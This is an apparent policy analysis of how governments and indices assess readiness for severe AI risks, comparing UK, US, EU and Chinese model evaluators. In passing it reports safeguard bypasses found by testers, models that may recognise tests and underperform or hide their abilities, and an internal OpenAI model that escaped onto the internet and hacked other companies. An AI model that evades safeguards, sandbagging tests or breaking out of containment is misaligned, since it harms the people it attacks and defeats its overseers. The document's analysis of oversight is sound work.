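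The assessors treat catastrophic and existential risks as one of five risk areas and link five indicators to it: safety research, red teaming, control of deployment, independent verification, and cross-border warnings. Fewer than half of the countries reach tier S or A on any of these. None of the 130 questions is specifically about biological weapons or loss of control, and an official report on deepfakes could satisfy the question about national research on AI risks. The assessment also leaves out military uses of AI. This excludes much of what the US government does with AI, since by Vaintrob's figures the Department of Defense accounts for most federal AI contracts.

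Some of the questions assess companies rather than governments. If a developer publishes the results of red teaming its own model, its home country earns a "yes", whether or not anyone in the government has read them. This favours the United States and China. Counting companies' work is reasonable in an assessment of countries, but it makes the technical grades weaker evidence of what officials understand.

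### How a country gets its grade

An invented country, Arvenia, shows how the rules work. The indicator on coordination and regulation asks seven questions:

| Question (shortened) | Arvenia |
|---|---|
| 1. Is there a national coordinating body or lead department for AI governance? | Yes |
| 2. Does it have documented responsibilities or procedures? | Yes |
| 3. Has a specific authority received legal powers to regulate AI? | No |
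| 4. Is there a national AI safety institute or equivalent? | No |
| 5. Has the coordinating body published meeting records, decisions or other outputs since 2024? | No |
| 6. Has the regulator issued guidance, reports or enforcement decisions since 2024? | No |
| 7. Have several departments jointly issued AI rules, investigated or taken action? | Yes |

The tiers depend on particular combinations of answers:

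- **S:** yes to all seven.
- **A:** yes to 1 and 3, and to 5 or 6. Alternatively, yes to 1 or 3, and to both 5 and 7.
- **B:** yes to 1 or 3, and to at least one of 5, 6 and 7.
- **C:** yes to at least one of 1, 3 and 4.
- **D:** anything less.

Arvenia has a coordinating body and has taken joint action, so it gets a B. If it then founds an excellent AI safety institute, which counts as an expert body, the answer to question 4 becomes "yes", but Arvenia stays at B because neither route to an A includes question 4. If the coordinating body instead publishes the record of a meeting, the answer to question 5 becomes "yes", and Arvenia rises to A by the second route.

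Having an institute raises a country's grade only from D to C, if it has nothing else, or from A to S, if it has everything else. The published percentages combine S and A, so founding an institute can never move a country into the group with "relatively stable arrangements" on this indicator.

The rule is defensible, since an institute without legal powers does not coordinate ministries or regulate companies. The assessors also give credit for institutes under other indicators. For safety research, a national research institution or programme is enough for a B, and a country cannot get an A without one. Funding for an institute can count as a dedicated governance budget under the indicator on government resources, and membership of the international network of institutes can count as participation in international bodies. One institute can therefore improve several grades, so treating those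 grades as independent signs of understanding would count the same institute repeatedly.

For incident response, tier S requires a country to have handled an actual AI incident since 2024, so a country that prevented every incident could not reach it. Such a country could still get an A if it has an emergency plan, has run an exercise, and has arrangements for its agencies to coordinate.

### Other indices of AI readiness

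Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) compiled the latest Government AI Readiness Index for the consultancy Oxford Insights. It measures how far the governments of 195 countries can use AI to benefit the public, based on 69 indicators under six pillars: policy capacity, governance, infrastructure, public-sector adoption, development and diffusion, and resilience. The United States ranks first, followed by France, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands and South Korea. China ranks eighth, up from 23rd a year earlier.

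The index covers severe risks mainly in its resilience pillar, which includes preparation for new national security threats as well as the social, economic and environmental effects of AI. Denmark ranks first on this pillar, the United Kingdom third, the United States ninth and China 11th. Kenya ranks 18th, ahead of Canada and the Netherlands, although it is 68th overall. Because the pillar's score combines so many concerns, it can't show which of these governments would respond best to the theft of a dangerous model.

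Small differences in rank may also come from scoring errors. The ranks that Oxford Insights first published in December 2025 put China sixth, South Korea eighth and the Philippines 49th (Cruz, 2025, *Philippines improves seven spots in Government AI Readiness Index*). Iida and colleagues issued a corrected version in January because the first contained wrong scores. China fell to eighth, South Korea rose to fifth and the Philippines rose to 43rd.

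The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) is about human rights. It assesses whether 135 governments protect people from harms caused by AI. Norway comes first, then Italy and Ireland. The average score is about 35 out of 100.

In *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026*, the companion paper on method, Adeleke, Adams and colleagues (2026) explain how countries are scored. Government policy makes up 60% of the score, the work of civil society organisations 10%, and general conditions such as the rule of law 30%. A country then loses between 4% and 10% of its score if researchers find credible evidence that its government has used AI in unacceptable ways, such as for social scoring, weapons or cyberattacks. One of the 17 policy indicators is safety and security, and most of the others concern matters such as children's rights, working conditions and public procurement.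 When Adeleke and colleagues left out one indicator at a time, removing the share of electricity from low-carbon sources changed the ranking most. That indicator does not measure how a country's ministers would handle a dangerous model.

The two indices agree about some countries and differ widely on others:

| Country | Oxford Insights rank (of 195) | Responsible AI rank (of 135) | Range of the Responsible AI rank under alternative methods |
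|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 27 | 21–33 |
| France | 2 | 4 | 3–6 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 7 | 6–11 |
| Netherlands | 4 | 5 | 5–13 |
| South Korea | 5 | 37 | 37–44 |
| Germany | 6 | 6 | 6–8 |
| Singapore | 7 | 40 | 38–51 |
| China | 8 | 42 | 40–72 |
| Norway | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Brazil | 22 | 11 | 8–20 |
| Italy | 25 | 2 | 2–3 |

Iida and colleagues' index gives higher scores for infrastructure and a strong AI industry, which helps the countries that build AI. Adams and colleagues' index gives higher scores for laws, and EU members gain a great deal from the EU's AI Act, which accounts for 51 of the 76 cases in which a policy area gained binding protection since the previous edition. Italy's second place on that index therefore partly reflects the EU's decisions rather than Italy's own. France, the Netherlands, Germany and the United Kingdom are in the top seven on both indices, which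 is mild evidence in their favour. Of the four, only the United Kingdom ranked that high without help from the AI Act. The evidence would be stronger if either index measured readiness for severe risks.

Indices from China put the United States and China close together at the top. Zeng Yi and several others who wrote the 24-country assessment also produce the AGILE Index. The latest edition, *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025), applies 43 indicators to 40 countries. Its guiding principle, that a country's level of governance should match its level of AI development, has no particular bearing on severe risks. *China emerges as leader in AI development and governance* reports that in an earlier edition, which covered 14 countries, the United States scored just over 70 and China came second with 68.5. China Daily's *Report ranks nation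 second after US* (2026) describes another Chinese governance index, released in July 2026, that also ranks the United States first and China second. The Global Index on Responsible AI, from the same summer, ranks the United States 27th and China 42nd, so an observer could support very different views of the two governments by choosing a different index.

International organisations have their own indices, which are mostly about the economy. Adeleke and colleagues describe the AI Preparedness Index of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) as a measure of readiness to adopt AI, covering digital infrastructure, human capital, innovation, economic integration and regulation. Singapore scored highest in the IMF's 2023 figures. The OECD (2026) created an index to measure national AI capabilities and track how far governments have carried out its recommendation on AI. A government could score very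 well on either index without having a plan for a dangerous training run.

### General measures of government

If a good civil service helps under any political system, general measures of government quality might be as useful as AI indices. The World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators rate more than 200 countries and territories on six aspects of government: voice and accountability, political stability, government effectiveness, regulatory quality, the rule of law and control of corruption. The ratings rely heavily on the perceptions of experts, businesses and households, and the World Bank does not combine the six into one score. The Blavatnik Index of Public Administration, from the University of Oxford, compares the civil services of 120 countries on leadership, policymaking, service delivery and staff management. Singapore came first in its 2024 edition, ahead of Norway.

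Indices of AI readiness and state capacity are not designed to measure how a government would handle severe AI risks. They are relevant to the later stages of a government's response, when staff have to carry out an order and check that a company complies. They are much less informative about whether anyone would interpret a test result correctly, since qualified staff can still misjudge a technology, as the International Energy Agency did with solar power.

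One practical advantage of the general measures is that a government can't improve its reputation for honesty or competence by publishing an AI strategy. But they are not independent of the AI indices. The Global Index on Responsible AI (Adeleke et al.) takes its rule-of-law scores from the World Bank, so combining it with the World Bank's figures counts some of the evidence twice.

### How weights decide the order

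Anyone who combines several scores into one has to decide how much each should count. Suppose an index has three components, and two invented countries receive these scores:

| Component | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Computing infrastructure | 90 | 60 |
| Published AI policy | 80 | 60 |
| Ability to test a model and stop it | 30 | 75 |

An index maker interested in economic benefits might give the first two components 40% each and the third 20%:

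Alder: 0.4 × 90 + 0.4 × 80 + 0.2 × 30 = 74

Birch: 0.4 × 60 + 0.4 × 60 + 0.2 × 75 = 63

Alder wins easily. Someone worried about severe risks might give the third component 60% and the others 20% each:

Alder: 0.2 × 90 + 0.2 × 80 + 0.6 × 30 = 52

Birch: 0.2 × 60 + 0.2 × 60 + 0.6 × 75 = 69

Birch now leads by a wide margin, though neither country has changed. If the first two components always have equal weight, the countries swap places when the third component's weight reaches about 36%. The right weight depends on what the index is for, so no statistical test can determine it.

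Equal weights don't remove the problem, even though they look neutral. If each score counts for a third, Alder averages 66.7 and Birch 65, so Alder is narrowly ahead because its strong infrastructure makes up for its inability to stop a model. An alternative is the geometric mean, the cube root of the three scores multiplied together, which a single low score pulls down more. It puts Birch ahead, with 64.6 to Alder's 60.

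The geometric mean is probably the better measure of a government's ability to make pivotal decisions, because these require several capacities at once, and more data centres cannot make up for a missing legal power. Letting strengths offset weaknesses is easier to justify in an index of economic readiness.

Adeleke and colleagues tested how much such choices matter by recalculating their ranking with 47 combinations of methods. Geometric averages and equal weights were among the changes that affected the ranking most. Even with the simpler, linear methods, only about a third of countries stayed within five places of their official rank, and another third moved by more than ten. South Africa is officially 77th, but alternative methods put it anywhere from 48th to 79th. Ranks at the top and bottom of the table changed much less, and Norway stayed first throughout the reported range.

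Publishing these ranges is useful because it lets readers ignore differences that depend on method. But the ranges cannot show whether the index measures the right thing. For that, an index of readiness for AI crises would need to be tested against a real crisis, as an index of pandemic preparedness was during COVID-19. No index of AI crisis readiness has had such a test so far.

### When assessors find nothing

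Most of these indices depend heavily on published documents. In the 24-country assessment, a "no" means that the assessors found no evidence in the sources they searched, and they acknowledge that the arrangement may still exist. A country with a secret emergency plan therefore gets the same "no" as a country without one.

A "no" is stronger evidence that a government lacks something when that government is open. In an invented example, half of open governments and half of secretive ones have a procedure for shutting down a dangerous model. Open governments that have one publish it nine times in ten, and secretive governments three times in ten. If assessors find nothing, the chance that the procedure exists anyway is about 9% for an open government (5 in 55) and about 41% for a secretive one (35 in 85). A gap in the British record would therefore be much stronger evidence that no procedure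 exists than the same gap in the Chinese record.

Iida and colleagues acknowledge that China's rank probably understates its capabilities, partly because the government discloses little about its AI projects and outsiders have limited access to data on how it uses AI. They don't estimate the size of the understatement. China scores 49 for public-sector adoption, compared with 93 for the United States, and outsiders can't easily tell how much of that gap is real.

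Openness can also count against a government. The Global Index on Responsible AI penalizes countries only where researchers find credible evidence of government misuse of AI, which they did in 35 countries, including Canada, Germany and the Netherlands. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that abuses may go unreported where civil society is weak, and that transparent governments may be penalized for their transparency. They kept the penalty because they consider misuse by governments too important to leave out and want to encourage others to investigate it.

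Secrecy is a bigger problem for severe risks than for most subjects. A government that had seriously prepared for the theft of model weights might classify its plans, its exercises and the lessons from them. Public indices would then miss some of the best evidence that it understands the risk, even in a democracy.

### Rewards for paper

Iida and colleagues note that governments use these indices as benchmarks. They also invite governments to submit evidence for the next edition, and their consultancy advises governments on AI. The invitation could correct real omissions, but it favours governments with staff to spare and shows all governments which kinds of document will raise their score.

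The policy capacity pillar covers a government's vision for AI, the resources it assigns to that vision, and its international cooperation. Australia, Egypt, Serbia and the United Kingdom all get the maximum of 100, while Switzerland gets 39, although Switzerland ranks 26th overall and Egypt 52nd. A high score is weak evidence that a government understands AI risks, since a government can adopt a strategy and join international initiatives without being able to interpret a safety evaluation.

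Even the Global Index on Responsible AI, which is meant to reward action, can give more credit for documents than for working programmes. For each policy indicator, a country can earn up to 16 points for laws, policies and guidelines and up to 6 for government programmes. A non-binding guideline that covers both the state and private organisations and does not exempt defence earns at least 7 points, even if nobody follows it, while a country with three working programmes but no such document earns 6.

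Adeleke and colleagues state that they measure whether governance measures exist and what they are like, not whether they work. In the main report, Adams and colleagues looked for evidence that governments were implementing their AI frameworks and found it in only 55% of cases, and in 45% in the Global South. Vilas Dhar, who heads the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, warns in a foreword that pressure for real protection can fade once nearly every government can point to a commitment. The findings support his warning. The researchers found training courses and workshops that put a framework into practice in 70 countries, but independent oversight bodies in only 28. An independent oversight body is much better evidence than workshops that a government could act on a warning.

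Others defend the publicity that indices create. The World Economic Forum's *Turning measurement into momentum so agile governance can keep pace with AI* (2025) argues that tracking AI governance can build trust and give citizens and businesses clarity. A poor grade may well help a reformer win funding for a testing team, but whether the government builds that team or only produces promotional material depends on what the index rewards.

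The World Internet Conference has the strongest safeguard against counting a rule as implemented just because it was adopted, since many of its higher tiers require a record of enforcement, an investigation or the handling of an incident. But the record of one meeting can sometimes be enough for a higher grade, as Arvenia's rise from B to A shows.

Another approach is to ask public servants how they experience AI in their daily work, as ITIF's *Public Sector AI Adoption Index 2026* (2026) does, because ambitious strategies do not automatically change practice. A ministry would find it harder to improve this kind of result by publishing another strategy. The index measures how well governments enable their staff to use AI, but an official can use a model every day without knowing how it could be misused.

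## Expert bodies inside government

A readiness index can record that a country has an AI safety institute, but these institutes may differ greatly in what they see and whom they advise. The best known are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the Trump administration recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts similar organisations in ten countries besides Britain. Such a body can help with a pivotal decision only if it gets the model in time and someone with power hears what it found.

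### From a model to a minister

An expert body first needs access to the models it evaluates. Evaluators who get only the public version of a model, with every safeguard on, learn what an ordinary customer could do with it. They also need a version that does not refuse harmful requests, to learn what someone who stole the weights could do. Finally, they need time to test the model before its release, and someone at the company who can explain how it was trained.

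Testing a model takes more than scoring its answers to a set of questions. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, points out that a model's performance increasingly depends on its *scaffolding*, the software that gives it tools and lets it work in steps. Evaluators have to try many set-ups to find out what the model can do at its best. They then read hundreds of pages of its written reasoning to see whether it solved a problem by brute force or failed only because the question was faulty. Some tests also need secret data. The US National Nuclear Security Administration, for example, has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a Top Secret environment since April 2024, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a mid-2026 analysis of the American and Chinese systems.

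What the evaluators can conclude depends partly on how many attempts they have time for. Suppose a model fails all *n* independent attempts at a task. At the usual 95% confidence level, the highest success rate still compatible with that result is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a model fails a task on all 20 attempts, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is about 14%. After 300 failures in a row, the bound is about 1%. A minister who hears that "the model could not do it" after 20 attempts may be dealing with a model that succeeds one time in ten. The bound also assumes that the model tried, which evaluators can't take for granted when models recognise tests.

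Someone then has to turn the result into a briefing. A useful one would tell the minister what the model did, how much more it lets a person do than a search engine would, what the team had no time to test, and which options will disappear and when. IFP reports that American policymakers seldom get anything like this. The government has too few experts to brief them often, and the briefings they do get tend to be high-level and sanitised. Nobody has the resources to answer some important questions, such as whether AI systems already running on classified networks have weaknesses an attacker could exploit.

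### Four systems compared

Britain, the United States, the European Union and China organise this work very differently. The staff figures for Britain and the EU date from 2025.

| | UK AISI | US CAISI | EU AI Office | China's institutes and ministries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | More than 100 | Its appropriation would pay for about 28 people | More than 125 staff of all kinds | Spread across many institutes |
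| Yearly budget | About $80 million | $10 million | Part of the European Commission's budget | No single budget |
| Pay and retention | Up to about £145,000, below private pay | Three heads between April and July 2026 | EU pay scales, slow hiring | Little public information |
| Computing power | Priority access to national supercomputers | Little; about $5.7 million a year under IFP's proposal | Buys in some testing | Belongs to individual institutes |
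| Early access to models | Voluntary, interrupted in autumn 2026 | Voluntary agreements with five developers | Documents by law; testing mainly once a model is on the market | Security assessment before public launch, by the internet regulator |
| Power to demand information | None | None | Yes, with fines | Regulator yes, institutes no |
| Independence | Part of a government department | Part of the Commerce Department; staff asked to report informally to the White House | Part of the Commission | Institutes have close ties to the state |
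| Route to the top | Prime Minister's AI adviser and the AI Taskforce | Informal, through a White House office | Through the Commission's hierarchy | Short for the internet regulator, uncertain for the institutes |

None of the bodies in the table is strong on every measure. Britain has the staff but lacks the legal power, and the EU has the reverse problem. The American centre is in the same country as most of the leading developers but has about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

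### Britain: skill without legal power

The British government announced £100 million for an AI taskforce in April 2023 and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November, at the time of the Bletchley Park summit. It renamed the body the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release, and with attracting excellent technical staff even though companies pay more.

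The institute's first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, drew on two years of its own tests. Models completed just over 10% of apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks in early 2024 and about half by the time of the report. The testers found a way around the safeguards of every system they examined, but safeguards against biological misuse were becoming harder to get around. The time testers needed to find a general method of bypassing them rose from ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. Findings like these are useful to a minister because they show that companies can improve their safeguards but that a patient attacker still gets through.

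The institute can do such work only while companies supply the models. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. It wanted to secure US systems before companies shared the models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a blunter reason: "because they're American companies". *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

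The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) reports that the Trump administration changed its mind and access resumed after 17 days. The interruption was short, but a company can release a model in less time. AISI kept the same staff, money and expertise throughout. It lost only access, the first link in the chain, but a request from a foreign government was enough to cut that off.

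The institute's link to the Prime Minister changed in the same month. Jade Leung had been both the Prime Minister's Adviser on AI and the institute's chief technology officer, so one person could report the institute's test results to the Prime Minister. According to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), Leung left both full-time posts at the end of September for personal reasons. Leung became the institute's vice-chair and Security Advisor to the government's AI Taskforce, alongside a part-time fellowship at Stanford. The Cabinet Office promised a new adviser to the Prime Minister "in due course".

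The appointment gives AISI representation on the taskforce and keeps an experienced person in government. But a vice-chair with another job has less time to take a surprising result to the Prime Minister's office in person. How well AISI's findings reach that office now depends a good deal on whether the new adviser can understand evaluations and how often the adviser speaks to the people who run them.

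### The United States: expertise on a small budget

According to the Asia Society, CAISI has more expertise in testing frontier models than any other part of the US government. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI have all agreed to let it evaluate advanced models, but it has little money to do so. It receives $10 million a year, according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). IFP put the figure at about $15 million for fiscal year 2026 because it included half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, which covered only 2025 and 2026.

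IFP proposes at least $84 million a year and 184 staff. Its assumptions show where the money would go, starting from an average cost of $350,000 per person, including overheads such as office space and benefits:

184 × $350,000 = $64.4 million

adding 10% for other overheads = $70.8 million

adding 10% of that for contracts and 8% for computing = $83.6 million

At the same cost per person, $10 million would pay for about 28 people and leave nothing for computing. The larger budget would let CAISI run its tests more often, cover more foreign models and work with the intelligence agencies. The share for computing, about $5.7 million, still seems small for testing systems that cost billions to train, although testing needs far less computing than training.

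The administration asked Congress for $27 million for fiscal year 2027, close to IFP's $26 million estimate for a minimal version of the centre. IFP also calculates that the United States would need to spend $850 million a year to match Britain as a share of total government spending. That looks too high, because US federal spending is only about four times British public spending. On the Associated Press's comparison of the two budgets, the equivalent would be a little over $300 million. The American centre is badly underfunded on either calculation.

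More money alone would not keep people in their jobs. According to the Asia Society, the White House pushed out CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, after four days in April 2026 because Burns had worked at Anthropic. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. The head of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the centre's parent agency, then took over as acting director (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In November the centre still had no permanent head and had lost other staff.

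The removal of Burns points to a problem for any government. Most people who know frontier models well have worked for a company that builds them. A former employee may be too kind to an old employer or too hard on its competitors, so a government is right to ask about shares and friendships. But if it excludes all former employees, it will have trouble finding anyone who can tell when a company's explanation of a test result is wrong.

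CAISI has also stopped publishing its evaluations. Administration officials reportedly told it in June to pause publication while they carried out a new executive order on AI, and by August members of Congress were asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that in the autumn the administration asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings that the industry dislikes. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money.

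Both may be right, because an evaluator needs enough access to power to be heard and enough independence to deliver bad news. An informal arrangement does little to protect that independence. A later IFP report recommends giving CAISI both a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet-level official and more autonomy. In June, a House committee approved a bill that would put the centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Legal status would make it harder for an administration to rename, redirect or close the centre, though it would not stop a president from dismissing its head.

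### The European Union: legal power at a distance

The EU AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, has much stronger legal powers than either AISI or CAISI. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as posing systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, unless the developer can show otherwise. The developer of such a model must notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The AI Office can demand documents. If these are not enough, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model and require access to it, including its source code.

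The Commission can then order the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, so there has been little time to see how the Commission uses them.

Their reach is limited in ways that matter for pivotal decisions. The Act mainly covers models that companies offer in Europe, so a developer in California could use a new model internally for months, to write code or speed up its own research, before any of these duties gave Brussels a clear view of it. An order to recall a model would also achieve little once its weights were public.

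Staffing is the other constraint. The AI Office had more than 125 employees in 2025, but they also promote AI in industry and research, coordinate national regulators and write guidance. The Office put about €9 million of technical work on safety testing out to tender that year. Contractors can bring skills that the Commission's hiring rules make hard to recruit, but the Office still needs staff who can tell whether a contractor has asked the right questions, and who know what to look for when they use the right to inspect source code.

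### China: many institutes and no single evaluator

China has no close equivalent of AISI or CAISI. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which appeared in February 2025, is a network of existing institutions and has the backing of senior figures such as the computer scientist Andrew Yao. The network does not test models, although several of its members do, according to the Asia Society. One member, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, published a framework for managing frontier risks in July 2025 with Concordia AI, an organisation that links Chinese and foreign safety researchers. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, whose head Zeng Yi also co-led the 24-country assessment, dates from 2025 too.

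These institutes study severe risks, and official documents reflect some of that work. Version 2.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, covers loss of control and misuse in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It also introduces a system for grading risks. But other bodies have the power to give orders. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, requires security assessments from developers of large language models and decides which generative AI services may register. Other ministries are responsible for industry, research, policing and intelligence, and the armed forces follow commercial AI through their own channels.

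The CAC's head is also a deputy head of the Communist Party's Propaganda Department. Officials in that position have more reason to check what a chatbot says about the Party than whether it can hide its abilities from testers. But the CAC has a short route to the leadership through a commission that includes Cai Qi, Xi Jinping's chief of staff, and the Asia Society expects its warnings to arrive quickly. A laboratory in Shanghai that found signs of loss of control would have to persuade one of several ministries that the problem was its responsibility.

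The Asia Society also observes that Chinese testers do not seem to be as closely embedded in developers as CAISI's are. But its account relies on public records, which contain little about the security services, so an unpublished testing programme may well exist.

### Smaller institutes

Other countries have set up expert bodies on a much smaller scale, often inside an existing institution. The figures below come mostly from their launch or first two years.

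| Country | Form | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | A research centre at Nanyang Technological University took on the role in 2024 | S$50 million when the centre opened in 2022 |
| Japan | Founded in 2024 inside a government IT agency | About 30 staff in late 2025, with a plan for about 200 |
| South Korea | Founded in 2024 at a state electronics research institute | About 30 staff planned |
| Canada | Founded in 2024 | C$50 million over five years |
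| France | Founded in 2025 to coordinate four existing public bodies | No separate legal status |
| India | Announced in 2025 as a hub with partner universities | About 0.2% of the national AI programme's budget is for "safe and trusted AI" |

Canada's institute gets about C$10 million a year, less than CAISI, and India's share is roughly 200 million rupees (a little over $2 million) over five years. Institutes of this size cannot test every important model, and few developers would give early access to a dozen such institutes. They can still be worth having, because thirty specialists are enough to read a British or American evaluation critically and explain it to their ministers, who would otherwise rely on the developer's summary.

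Sharing tools makes this cheaper. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that several national institutes, including the American one, already use Inspect, AISI's free software for running evaluations. But institutes that use the same tests may miss the same dangers, like the three advisers who all relied on one company briefing. Japan would add more to what is known about a model by testing something Britain had not than by repeating Britain's tests.

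### The expertise-authority gap

The Asia Society finds a gap between expertise and authority in both the US and Chinese governments. It looks for five functions: testing models, assessing threats to national security, weighing the effects on industry, conducting diplomacy and getting a decision from top leaders. Both governments have agencies for each function, but neither has an institution that combines all five.

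In the United States, CAISI can test models and make recommendations but can't block a release. The National Security Agency (NSA) has more political weight and deep expertise in hacking and code-breaking, but it wasn't built to test how models behave. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defends power grids and hospitals, yet IFP reports that it had no access to Anthropic's Mythos, a model with strong hacking skills, weeks after the model's release. The June 2026 executive order gave security agencies the lead in a voluntary process for testing cyber capabilities, in coordination with CAISI. This process may overlook biological risks or a model that resists control.

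Diplomats and White House staff led the American side in the first US-China government talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, and foreign ministry officials led the Chinese side. The talks did not continue under the next US administration. The Asia Society attributes this mainly to the lack of institutions with both technical knowledge and authority. That is plausible, but the new administration could have dropped the talks for political reasons even if all the delegates had been technical experts.

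Washington's arrangements have changed since that analysis. In October, President Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of AI policy and of a task force with 120 days to report on risks and opportunities (DiMolfetta, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, 2026). CISA was not on the task force, which experts said could make it harder to work with the companies that run critical infrastructure (Geller, *As the White House touts its AI task force*, 2026). In November, the White House replaced its cyber director, Sean Cairncross, whose office had tried to become the lead agency for frontier models (DiMolfetta, *Pentagon CIO replaces White House cyber director Sean Cairncross in major shakeup*, 2026). Clayton also took over that office temporarily (DiMolfetta, *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*, 2026).

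Responsibility is now clearer, which helps in an emergency. But one official with three jobs has little time for any of them, and the best testers of frontier models still work in a different department. If CAISI's evaluations reach Clayton without passing through several offices that can rewrite them, the gap between the departments will have narrowed.

Britain only partly fits the pattern. Its experts have had unusually good access to the Prime Minister, so they have had less trouble getting senior people to listen. But the Prime Minister has too little authority over what the experts are worried about. AISI cannot compel a company to share a model, and no British official can stop a training run in California.

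In the EU, the law puts expertise and authority in the same institution. The AI Office evaluates models, and the Commission, which it is part of, can restrict them. But the Office may have too few specialists for the powers it holds. The Commission also does not control armies or intelligence services, and the AI Act exempts military and national security uses, so a crisis involving stolen model weights or an AI-enabled attack would quickly become a matter for 27 national governments. Only some of those governments have an expert body of their own.

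Some separation of experts from power is deliberate and healthy, because voters can't remove an evaluator, and people who study one danger all day may give it too much weight against others. But a government still needs a short and reliable path between its experts and its decision-makers. An organisation chart cannot show whether it has one, so an observer would learn more from one dated example of a test result that changed a minister's decision.

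### What evaluators can see

Even a well-staffed body with direct access to the president can only report what it has seen. A private assessment from autumn 2026 shows how much a company can reveal to an outsider, and how little of that may become public. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test results, computing, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

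METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. One benchmark gave 1.9 times, but a version that included other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for most of the speed-up, perhaps 80%.

The range matters for planning. Progress that would have taken 24 months at the old pace would take about 18 months at 1.3 times the speed, 12 at twice the speed and 8 at three times. A government that needs a year to hire a testing team would be in time at 1.3 times the speed but too late at three times. METR couldn't rule out either speed, even with better access than most governments are likely to get.

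Readers of the published assessment know less than METR does. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other developers advance faster. This is a serious reason, since publishing methods for faster AI research could worsen the risk METR was studying. But withholding the material also serves the company's commercial interest, and outsiders cannot tell how much each consideration influenced a given cut.

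METR could say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published its highest-level conclusions freely. The public therefore knows roughly where evidence was withheld, but cannot check that evidence. Much of it could also plausibly be interpreted in several ways, so another team with the same access might have reached a different estimate.

An earlier document was worded differently in its private and public versions. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the overall figure was plausibly higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed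 that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found that those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. An official who had only the public version would probably have concluded that there was more time.

It is hardest to establish what governments knew. METR is a nonprofit, and its access gave no ministry the right to see the redacted evidence. Anthropic may have shown some of it to American officials under a voluntary agreement, and the EU AI Office could ask for documents on models that the company sells in Europe. Either could have happened without public knowledge. The redactions therefore do not prove that governments lacked the evidence, but a government has to ask whether any of its officials have seen it rather than assume that they have.

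A private evaluator that worked under a company's redaction rights told Americans more about the pace of AI research at Anthropic than CAISI, their own government's testing centre, which had stopped publishing.

### Should access be compulsory?

Companies voluntarily give AISI and CAISI access to unreleased models. Critics argue that this makes the evaluators dependent on the firms they evaluate. A company that dislikes a finding can offer less time with its next model, or a more restricted version, without making a threat. An evaluator who knows this has a reason to phrase bad news gently. Outsiders rarely see first drafts, so they would find this caution hard to detect.

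Voluntary arrangements also let companies decide which subjects to leave out. IFP notes that US law requires almost no disclosure about how far companies have automated their own research. It gives the example of an OpenAI model, used only inside the company, that got onto the open internet and hacked into other companies' systems. Neither California's nor New York's frontier AI law would have required OpenAI to disclose this. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, says that critical information about frontier AI remains in private hands, unlike information about earlier technologies that the government funded or developed itself.

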